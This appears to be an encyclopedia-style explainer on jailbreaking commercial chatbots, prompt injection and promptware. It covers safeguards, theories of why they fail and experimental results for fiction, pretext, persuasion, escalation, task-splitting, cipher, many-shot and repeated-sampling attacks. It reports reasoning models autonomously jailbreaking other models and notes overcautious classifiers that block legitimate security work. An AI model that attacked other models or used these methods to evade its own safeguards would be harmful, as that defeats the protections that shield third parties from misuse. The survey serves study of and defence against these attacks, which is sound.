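# Jailbreaking commercial chatbots for illegal use, and promptware

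## What chatbots refuse, and what jailbreak, prompt injection and promptware mean

Commercial chatbots are conversational AI products that companies offer to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text. Many people now use these models as agents, which can run commands and work through a long job without a prompt for every step. Other companies build the models into their own software through a programming interface. The makers prohibit uses such as fraud and malware, and add safeguards to stop or limit them. Jailbreaking a chatbot means getting it to do something those safeguards should have made it refuse. People do this for research, for amusement or to commit crimes. Promptware, a newer term, refers to prompts that act as malware inside an application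 built on a language model, where the victim is usually the person using the application.

### What happens to a prohibited request

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) includes an example of a request that the company's chatbot normally turns down. A user asks for an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a publicly known vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. OpenAI says an ordinary user of GPT‑5.5 gets either a notice warning of a possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal to write the exploit, along with an offer of something defensive, such as a script that checks whether a website runs an affected version.

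Chatbots learn through training to refuse a request and offer an alternative. A model first acquires general abilities, and its developer then trains it further to decline requests the developer considers harmful, without removing those abilities. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academic security researchers, describes the result as a boundary of willingness, meaning that the model can perform the task but will not.

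A company that builds an application on the model can add system instructions, or a system prompt, which the application places before the user's input. IBM's explainer *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app whose instructions tell the model to translate English into French and to leave profanity alone. Writing such instructions takes no programming. They are vulnerable because the developer's instructions and the user's words both reach the model as ordinary language, so the model can distinguish an instruction from text to translate only through its training and the wording.

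The warning notice is a sign of another safeguard, the classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that check the user's requests and the model's answers during a conversation. When one blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic first released in June 2026, the user sees a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses the same arrangement for biology, with Opus 5 as the fallback. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI has added classifiers that work on a model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it computes.

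Anthropic deliberately allows only requests that look very clearly safe, so its classifier also blocks many that are probably innocent. Anthropic calls the range these requests fall in the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and a classifier it added later the same month flagged even more routine coding and debugging. A block is therefore poor evidence that the user meant harm.

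Users can lose their accounts even if their requests pass every check, because developers also analyse conversations afterwards. This analysis matters most against task splitting, where a user divides a prohibited job into requests that each look harmless. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts, a subset of those banned, chosen because the company knew enough about what each user had done. OpenAI also revokes access when it detects people using its tools to plan violence.

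An account's history can also affect a chatbot's replies, so two people who type the same sentence may get different answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT‑6 Astra, its September 2026 model, was trained so that OpenAI can make refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Testing is needed to show how well these safeguards withstand attacks, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof.

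### What the usage policies prohibit

Written rules underlie the safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Both companies prohibit fraud and scams, malicious hacking, weapons development and the sexual exploitation of children, among other things. Both also prohibit jailbreaking itself. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its guardrails without prior authorization, and names jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. OpenAI prohibits "circumventing our safeguards" and, separately, "unsolicited safety testing", so an outside researcher who probes ChatGPT uninvited breaks the rules even if nobody is harmed. Penalties range from a warning to loss of the account, and OpenAI lets users appeal.

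Chatbot makers prohibit some uses that are legal. OpenAI bars academic dishonesty and real-money gambling, and Anthropic bars erotic chat, each of which is legal in some places. Someone can therefore jailbreak a chatbot and get what its maker forbids without breaking the law. According to IBM, prompt injection likewise becomes unlawful only through what a person does with it.

Whether hacking is legitimate depends almost entirely on permission. Anthropic prohibits discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". It expressly allows security work on systems that users own or have permission to test, and on those covered by a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A bank may hire a penetration tester to break into its network and explain how it was possible. A thief who commits a crime by breaking into the same network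 may have sent a chatbot exactly the same request as the tester.

In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic describes how its classifiers handle dual-use requests, which can serve both attackers and defenders. Ransomware, malware development and extracting stolen data are prohibited uses, which the classifiers are meant to block regardless of who asks, even though defenders regularly use some of the same techniques. Penetration testing and writing exploits are high-risk dual use. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work daily, but blocks it on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to known good actors. Scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use, and many such requests get through, though the safety margin catches a large fraction. Debugging, log analysis and fixing known flaws are considered benign. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful uses differ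 in who is doing the work and under what authorization, neither of which a classifier can check from the conversation alone.

### Tiered access for vetted professionals

Developers have responded by checking the person instead of the prompt. When the React request comes from an account that OpenAI has vetted, GPT‑5.5 writes the exploit, supplies a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on and documents the steps. If the user then asks for a test against a live website, the model refuses again. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which is available to a smaller group of users who have passed stronger verification, complies. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse fewer security tasks and did not intend it to be much more capable.

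OpenAI has since reorganised the scheme into two tiers, which its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced in August. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives access to general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorized defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for cybersecurity. There is demand for such access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

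Anthropic publishes its entry requirements in detail. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three tiers since October:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply as well as organizations, and an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
- Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing and exploit development, for organizations only and for up to 75 users. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and some proof of recent work, such as a client reference.
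- Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test systems like power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent remain prohibited in every tier. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse.

Such programs check permission through paperwork rather than in the conversation, where anyone can claim to have it. This does not settle the question completely, because Anthropic can verify that an in-house testing team exists and has credentials, but it asks the team to confirm that each test has consent.

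### Four terms

A **jailbreak** is input that gets a model to do something its safeguards were meant to prevent. One old method, which IBM describes, is to ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works for most of the prohibited requests on a given system.

In **direct prompt injection**, the user types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer. The data scientist Riley Goodside drew public attention to it in September 2022 with a simple translation app. When the text to be translated included an instruction to ignore the task and print a phrase the user had chosen, the model printed the phrase. The programmer Simon Willison named the flaw a day later.

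In **indirect prompt injection**, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file instead of typing them into the chatbot. They take effect when someone else's chatbot reads that content. In IBM's example, the instructions are in a forum post, and when a user asks for a summary of the discussion, the summary directs the user to a phishing site. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker.

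Brodt and colleagues define **promptware** as a family of prompts engineered to behave like malware by abusing an application's context, permissions and functions. The prompt may be text, an image or a sound recording. The term is new and loosely defined, but it excludes ordinary software exploits such as memory corruption, even in an application that contains a language model. Promptware also differs from AI-enabled malware, conventional malicious software that calls on a language model while it runs.

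| | Who writes the prompt | Who operates the chatbot | Who suffers the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The same user | Usually outsiders, such as fraud victims; sometimes nobody |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The same user | Often the company that runs the application; sometimes outsiders |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, who plants it in a page, email or file | An unsuspecting user | That user, or the user's employer |
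| Promptware | An attacker, usually by the indirect route | Usually an unsuspecting user | The user, and others whom the application can reach |

The rows overlap. Brodt and colleagues treat injection as the way an attacker gains access and jailbreaking as a later step, but concede that the boundary between them is "often ill-defined". An injected instruction may include a jailbreak, but it may not need one. For example, an email assistant forwards messages every day, so its training did not teach it to refuse an order to forward one more.

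### Crime without a jailbreak, and the disputed line

Criminals often need no jailbreak either. The usage policies prohibit certain uses, but a request does not always reveal how the text will be used. A courier firm might ask a chatbot to draft a polite message asking a customer to confirm a delivery address, or to translate it into Portuguese. The same request from a fraudster violates either company's policy, but the chatbot receives the same words. A user who does not mention the purpose has not bypassed any safeguard. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers block some of the activities that these leave out, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

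It is less clear whether lying about the purpose of a request counts as jailbreaking. A false claim about who is asking or why, for instance that the user owns the target or was hired to test it, is a pretext. Attackers used one in a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, using Claude's coding agent for much of the work. An account of the campaign that users quoted on the forum Hacker News called the method jailbreaking, but one commenter there described it as nothing more than telling Claude that it was a well-meaning security researcher and asking it to look for vulnerabilities.

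Definitions of a jailbreak differ, and any count of jailbreaks depends on which one is used. Anthropic has described jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting", which doesn't fit a sentence that thousands of honest testers could also write. Brodt and colleagues include any technique that causes a model to do what it was trained to refuse, so a lie counts if the model would have refused the same request without it. This test is more useful because someone can try the request both ways and compare. However, it also counts as model failures some cases in which the model gave a reasonable answer to the person it had been told about, and what was missing was an identity check.

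In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic maintained that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, since several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, could find the same flaws. The company had a commercial interest in that reading, but comparison with weaker models is a sensible way to judge how much a bypass exposes.

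Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale on that principle with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain), how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw then, when no other tool could, it would have scored high on capability gain. The same discovery today would rate 0 because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

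## Why safeguards can be talked around: the theoretical explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people can get around a chatbot's safeguards. Some concern the training that teaches models to refuse, which developers might improve. Others would apply to any safeguard that relies only on the text of a conversation.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in refusal training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. For example, a user can add harmless-looking rules about how the answer should begin or which words it should avoid. Following these rules makes a standard refusal hard to write, and once an answer has begun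 helpfully, a refusal would be unlike most of the text the model learned from. When Wei and colleagues reversed the rules about wording, GPT‑4 stopped complying, so the effect came from what the rules required rather than from the extra text.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Models learn from far more, and more varied, text than developers use to train them to refuse. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having learned to refuse it in that form. GPT‑4 could read one encoding that GPT‑3.5 Turbo could not, and it answered some prohibited requests written in that encoding.

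Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve either problem. As models gain new abilities, attackers can put requests in new forms. The conflict between goals comes from the training method, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour while also teaching it to refuse. Patching known attacks also had limited success. In their tests, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request in the same format, but other methods still worked.

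This evidence is indirect, because outsiders could not inspect the training of GPT‑4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination falls outside what its refusal training covered. It also counts a claim such as "for research" as a case of competing objectives, even though the claim may be true.

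### Behaviour that training makes rarer but does not remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, modelled a chatbot as a mixture of a badly behaved text generator and a well-behaved one:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities its bad and good components assign to it. α is the bad component's weight before any prompt, and refusal training makes it small. A prompt shifts the weights. If the bad component is much more likely than the good one to produce the text so far, it gains influence over what comes next. Each sentence of such text multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by roughly e^β, where β measures how sharply the two components differ.

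The theorem scores behaviour from −1 to +1 and assumes that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number γ. It also assumes that α is greater than zero and that the components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. Then some prompt exists that brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any margin ε above zero. The number of sentences this takes is at most about

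(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If α is one in 500 million, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad component a million times rarer raises the result only to 3.8. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models, although they studied traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not help with crime.

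Other precautions lengthen the prompt needed to make the model misbehave, but don't rule it out. A developer's system instructions add to the required length in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and strengthen the good component, so the user has to write more. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved adds only (log n)/β sentences. To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and fed its sentences to the original, which began behaving badly after a few of them. They used the copy as a stand-in for the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model.

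The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely. It also concerns only the next sentence, which is far less than a full set of correct instructions. It describes only what a fixed model would write, so it does not cover external filters or account bans. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but with numbers like these the limit would be too short for ordinary use.

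Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, studied how rephrasing a request can get a model to answer it even though the model still recognises it as harmful. They define a refusal-escape direction as a small change to the numbers representing the input that moves the model towards answering without changing its interpretation of the request as harmful. They proved that these directions break down exactly into contributions from different parts of the model. Some of those parts contribute almost everywhere unless special mathematical conditions hold. The layers that do most of the model's computation would then have to cancel the contributions without damaging ordinary answers, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

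The trade-off depends on the assumption that a model represents harmful meaning in an identifiable set of directions. The analysis also treats input as continuously adjustable, whereas a user has to choose actual words. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit that holds for every training algorithm, but only for a given starting model and a given way of scoring its answers, so developers could still gain by changing either.

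### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after refusal training and found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model generates one at a time. When the researchers wrote the opening of a refusal for a Llama‑2‑7B model without refusal training, its share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the opening. A model with refusal training often continued with harmful content once its answer had begun that way.

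The training examples help to explain this, because the people who write them do not start giving harmful instructions and then change their minds. A model that learns by trial and error soon begins all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it gets almost no practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already started.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned a related explanation into a theorem. After the opening of a refusal, even an untrained model can predict much of the rest, so later tokens produce little error for training to correct. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the corrections there shrink in proportion to the square root of ε. In real models, Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities nearer 0.5, which they regard as support for a softer version of the assumption. *Rethinking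 Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for weak training late in an answer, which is that later tokens have fewer predictions left to influence.

Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot usually cannot write the start of its answer, although they can ask for a particular opening. Anyone running a downloadable model can write the opening themselves. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's programming interface also allowed this.

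To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained Llama‑2‑7B‑Chat on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The training cut the success rate of attacks that supplied the first five tokens of the answer from 42% to 3%, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Fine-tuning, the extra training with which customers adapt a model, normally destroyed the model's refusals when it used 100 harmful examples. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of an answer preserved most of the refusals.

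Lyu and colleagues then showed that training deeper into the answer is not enough. When they placed a harmful passage partway through a refusal, a model trained Qi's way continued the passage in 18% to 34% of cases, depending on its length. They trained another version to recover from the most damaging of 32 insertion points in each example, and it continued the passage in only 3% to 6% of cases.

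Other researchers have tried to spread the effect of safety training more widely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged training programme that made unsafe text about three times less favoured overall than standard training did, on a logarithmic measure, and the improvement continued well into the answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained the model's reasoning, which produced lasting changes on safety questions but few on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained the model to assess a request before committing to a decision. Overwriting that decision still changed how safe the reply was, although training had also made the text after it more resistant.

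*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead uses information already present in the model. Researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal state there. That state differed between harmful and harmless answers, and the difference became clearer as the answer went on.

Much of this evidence measures how far training changed the model's predictions. Such measurements can show whether training affected the later tokens, but not whether the model would resist a prompt that makes the request itself look legitimate.

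### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A separate classifier can still block a request that the model would answer. Wei and colleagues argued that the classifier would need to be about as sophisticated as the model, because it cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot read. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, using cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

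In this construction, the attacker starts with a generator that produces many different innocent prompts by choosing their wording at random. The attacker replaces those random choices with an encrypted message that looks equally random, so the resulting prompt still reads as innocent. The key to the message is the solution to a puzzle, which may require squaring a number t times in succession, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. The attacker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. The model has to do all the squarings, but it has enough time to finish them. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, assuming that such puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. It could stop these attacks only by rejecting innocent prompts at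 practically the same rate.

Ball and colleagues also proved a result for filters that check answers, including filters that run longer than the model. They assumed the harm in an answer may be hidden behind a puzzle, so that it becomes apparent only when someone acts on the answer.

The theorems show that some models cannot be filtered in this way. They do not show that ChatGPT or Claude is such a model, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they constructed may behave in a contrived way. The theorems also do not rule out a prompt filter as powerful as the model, though it would be expensive and would itself need to be trustworthy. Nor do they rule out safeguards with access to the model's internals, such as OpenAI's classifiers that read activations.

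A filter as powerful as the model it protects can still be unreliable. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a second copy of each of 11 models to filter requests to the first. On average, the filters let through about 2% of harmful requests disguised as programming tasks but 75% of those framed as questions about the past. Across eight attack methods, attacks that looked more like normal requests generally passed more often, though this was only a correlation. They did not measure how many legitimate requests the filters would block.

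### The same words from an honest user and a liar

Ana and Ben live with their sister. Each asks a chatbot to write a message finding out when she will be home, without revealing why, and each says they are planning a surprise party. Ana is telling the truth, but Ben wants to borrow his sister's bicycle without asking. The chatbot receives exactly the same words from both, so it cannot tell them apart, however intelligent it is. Any rule that depends only on those words has to treat them alike, which means either helping Ben or refusing Ana.

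*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) builds its test cases on the same principle, pairing a single question, such as how to light a fire without matches, with a harmless motive and a malicious one. The best policy depends on how many people lie about their motives and how much damage they can do. If one asker in a hundred is lying, helping everyone is worthwhile on average unless the harm from a liar is more than 99 times the benefit to an honest user. Xu and colleagues surveyed users about ambiguous everyday requests and found that many wanted answers to some of them despite the potential for misuse, but users disagreed about where to draw the line.

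Cybersecurity experts have similar difficulty classifying requests. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three experts sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups of 50 each, keeping only those on which all three agreed. They had to discuss borderline cases because no mechanical rule could settle the classification, which often depended on operational detail and on missing information about authorization.

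Task splitting follows from the same problem. Ben could ask for the message in one conversation, for advice on a squeaky gate in another, and for help adjusting a bicycle saddle in a third. Honest people ask all of these questions, and Ben's purpose becomes clear only when someone puts them together. The safeguard in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) checks the whole conversation, since malicious intent may emerge gradually, but it would still miss Ben if he used separate accounts or different companies' chatbots.

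Text still has some value as evidence, because some requests make sense only for a criminal and many criminals state their purpose. Developers can also use information from outside the conversation, such as account history and the identity checks in tiered access programs.

### Instructions and data in the same stream

In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from someone other than the user, so the user does not have to lie. Developers use hidden tags to mark which text comes from the user and which comes from a web page or tool, and they train the model to obey the user and treat the other text as information. But the model still receives all the text as a single stream. Earlier experiments had shown that models often ignore these boundaries, but not whether they misidentify the source or identify it correctly and obey anyway.

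Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, concluded that models misidentify the source of text. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, which tag surrounded each passage. They then gave four models text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output. The style outweighed the tag, and the classifier gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user and no more than 20% that it came from a tool.

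This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% when the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a user's words, and 70% when the resemblance was strongest. Ye and colleagues used the same command throughout and varied only the text around it, so the command itself is less likely to explain the difference. However, they examined the internal activity of only four models, all of moderate size, and their method assumes that a model represents these roles in a fairly simple way.

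Training can still teach models to resist familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues tested six models as agents, and five almost never obeyed a standard injected command. The researchers attribute this to memorised patterns, which a new attack may not match. Relying on such patterns can also cause problems for legitimate users, since a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as an attack may refuse when its own user asks.

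## Families of jailbreak and what controlled experiments found

In most jailbreak experiments, researchers compile a list of prohibited requests, rewrite each one using the technique they want to test, and send it to a model. A person or a program then judges whether the answer counts as a success. The attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. A different judge or a larger number of attempts can change the rate greatly, so figures from different experiments are rarely comparable.

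### Stories, false reasons and persuasion

Many jailbreaks present a prohibited request as fiction. The user asks for the material as part of a story or tells the model to answer as a character with no rules. Both approaches create the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested a science-fiction story told in several layers. They tried it with 50 requests on three small downloadable models (Llama 2‑7B, Vicuna‑7B and Qwen3‑8B) and had another language model judge whether the answers were specific and convincing. The story worked in 56 of the 150 combinations of request and model (37%), compared with 12 (8%) for the same requests without a story.

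Fiction seems much less effective against the classifiers on recent commercial models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks with 25 prohibited biology requests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A few automated, injection and cipher attacks often got past the company's classifier, but the rest, including role-play, hardly ever did. Anthropic built that classifier to stop help with biological weapons, so the result is weak evidence about whether a story could get a model to write a phishing email.

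Users often combine a pretext (a false reason for asking) with persuasion such as flattery. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations. The 70 requests covered seven areas, including cybercrime and weapons. The attacking models flattered the target or built rapport in 85% of their messages, and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%. Claude 4 Sonnet gave answers with the highest harm grade to 2 of the 70 requests, compared with 43 for GPT‑4o and 63 for DeepSeek‑V3. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no model gave such answers to more than 3 of the 70.

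All nine models were available in 2025, so the gap between them suggests that resistance depends heavily on how a developer trains and protects its model. The experiment can't show how much the pretexts contributed, because the attackers mixed them with flattery, hypothetical scenarios and technical jargon.

Nguyen and colleagues tested persuasion in single messages by having a separate model reword each request using five techniques. At least one version worked for each of the 50 requests on Vicuna, for 18 on Qwen3 and for 11 on Llama 2. Llama 2 is about two years older than Qwen3, so newer models are not always harder to persuade.

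### Long conversations and divided tasks

In gradual escalation, the user starts with harmless questions, builds on the answers, and asks for prohibited material only once the model's answers already rely on most of the premises. Many safeguards work best when a single message makes the harmful purpose plain, but none of the early messages in this method reveals it.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set. Earlier papers had allowed some attacks many more turns and retries than others, and when the researchers gave all five the same allowance, some lost much of their advantage. An attack's success depended more on how it composed its next message than on how it revised a failed one or decided when to start again. The researchers then combined parts of two attacks, and the result beat both originals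 on 19 of 21 models, which included commercial ones. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often than single messages with the same aim.

Escalation used to take skill and patience. *M2S* (2025) cites 2024 experiments in which people succeeded with over 70% of HarmBench requests by talking to a model over several turns. Automated single-message attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against strong defences. Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment showed that attacking models can now hold these conversations themselves.

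In task splitting, unlike escalation, the user may never ask for anything that looks prohibited. Hagendorff and colleagues cite earlier experiments that spread the parts of a request over one conversation. The usual scoring works badly for this method because a judge compares each answer with the full prohibited request. It would mark a harmless part as a failed jailbreak even if the user ended up with everything needed. A fairer test would score the assembled result and compare it with what the same person could put together without the model.

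### Encodings, translations and long lists of examples

Users can also write a request in a cipher or a language that is rare in the training text, which exploits the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues identified.

Early results for translation were misleading. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT‑4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, but most of the answers were empty or incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues tried four such languages for each request, and their language-model judge counted only 4 successes in 150 combinations of request and model.

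Ciphers accounted for 19 of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, and the most complex got past Anthropic's biology classifier between 52% and 92% of the time. The model still had to decode the request, which reduced its accuracy by roughly a third. This loss depends on the model, since Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, could not.

Another technique is to fill a long prompt with invented exchanges in which a chatbot complies with harmful requests, hoping the model will continue the pattern. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tried up to 200 examples on a copy of Llama 3.1 70B that they had instructed to refuse biology questions. The model answered fewer than 20% of 1,000 questions. Nguyen and colleagues used 20 examples and succeeded with one of 50 requests on Qwen3 and none on Llama 2. Long lists of examples have worked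 better when combined with repeated attempts.

### Repeated variation and automated search

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, randomly changing the letters and capitals each time. At least one attempt worked for 89% of the requests on GPT‑4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude, a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time. On GPT‑4o, 100 attempts per request cost about $9 and worked for 50% of requests. Over 500 attempts, random changes worked between 3.5 and 22 times as often as sending the request unchanged. Adding a long list of examples cut the attempts needed to reach 74% on Claude from 6,000 to 274.

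Developers have since replaced those models, so the percentages may no longer apply. The method still matters because it requires no knowledge of how the target works and exploits randomness that chatbots still have.

An attacking model can search more efficiently by reading each refusal and revising its next attempt. Souly and colleagues compared 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests to GPT‑4o, GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. A language model wrote the two most effective jailbreaks, one by repeated revision and the other by persuasion. Most of the 37 scored poorly, but an attacker who picked the best one for each request would have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on every model.

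Reasoning models have made this kind of search simpler because they need only written instructions, though some are much better at it than others. Of the attackers Hagendorff and colleagues tested, DeepSeek‑R1 obtained a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

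Other searches alter a prompt's text without using persuasion. Some older ones used a downloadable model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that made it comply. Souly and colleagues found that such strings worked on GPT‑3.5 Turbo but not on GPT‑4o or Llama 3.1 70B.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a 2026 method, needs no access to the system's internals. It searches for text that, when placed before a request, gets the request past a safety classifier. Zhu and colleagues ran the search once against Anthropic's biology classifier, and the resulting texts got past it in 92% to 100% of cases on the three protected Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. They say a well-resourced adversary could use the method, but most criminals don't have such resources.

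### Counting successes

In symbols, if a test has n requests and allows up to K attempts at each, the usual formula is:

attack success rate = (number of requests with at least one success in K attempts) / n

Suppose researchers send 50 requests 100 times each, and 25 of the requests each produce one harmful answer. The success rate is 50% per request but 0.5% per attempt (25 in 5,000), and a headline could correctly use either figure.

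The success rate rises further when results are combined across attackers and targets. Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall rate of 97%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the four attackers got a top-scoring answer from at least one of the nine targets. A typical attempt, or even a typical pairing of models, did not necessarily have a 97% chance of success.

If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

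1 − (1 − p)^K

If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, without any improvement in the method.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how giving one jailbreak more attempts than another can distort comparisons. An earlier paper had reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one, but the new method got 392 answers to each request and the older method got one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2‑7B 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random. The success rate was 83%, close to the 88% that another paper had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks,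 though the two papers used slightly different judges.

### Why attempts are not independent

Requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests in a test have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request break about 43% of them, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% chance. No number of attempts could break more than half. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the share broken stays at 1% however many attempts are made.

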